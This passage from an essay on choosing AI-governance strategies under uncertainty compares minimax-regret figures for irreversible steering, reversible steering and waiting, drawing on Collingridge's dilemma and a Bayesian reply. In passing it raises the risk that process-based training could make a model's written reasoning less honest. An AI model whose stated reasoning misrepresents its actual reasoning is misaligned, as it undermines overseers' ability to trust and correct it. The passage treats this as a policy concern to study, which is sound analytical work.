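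People can choose without *p* by picking the option with the smallest worst regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best choice. Steering irreversibly could fall short by 65, if the rival isn't safer. Steering in a way that is easier to undo could fall short by 35. Waiting with *s* at 0.9, and then steering if no evidence arrives, could fall short by 23, if the rival is safer and acting at once would have gained 95. This rule therefore favours waiting, whereas the averages favoured steering that is easier to undo. If *s* is 0.5, waiting could fall short by 55, and the rule also favours steering that is easier to undo. The rule is closer to Collingridge's test of insensitivity to error, but it still uses *q* and *s*, which are guesses too. Gan's method has the same limitation, because it replaces a probability with the lowest productivity that a regulator can't rule out, which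 someone has to judge.

The Bayesian reply is convincing for the outcomes in the model but weaker against Collingridge's point about outcomes that nobody has listed. A funder assessing process-based training in 2022, for example, would probably not have listed the danger that it might make a model's written reasoning less honest. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for surprises but can't say how good or bad they will be. Being able to undo a steer gives some protection against such surprises, provided somebody is still looking for mistakes that nobody predicted.
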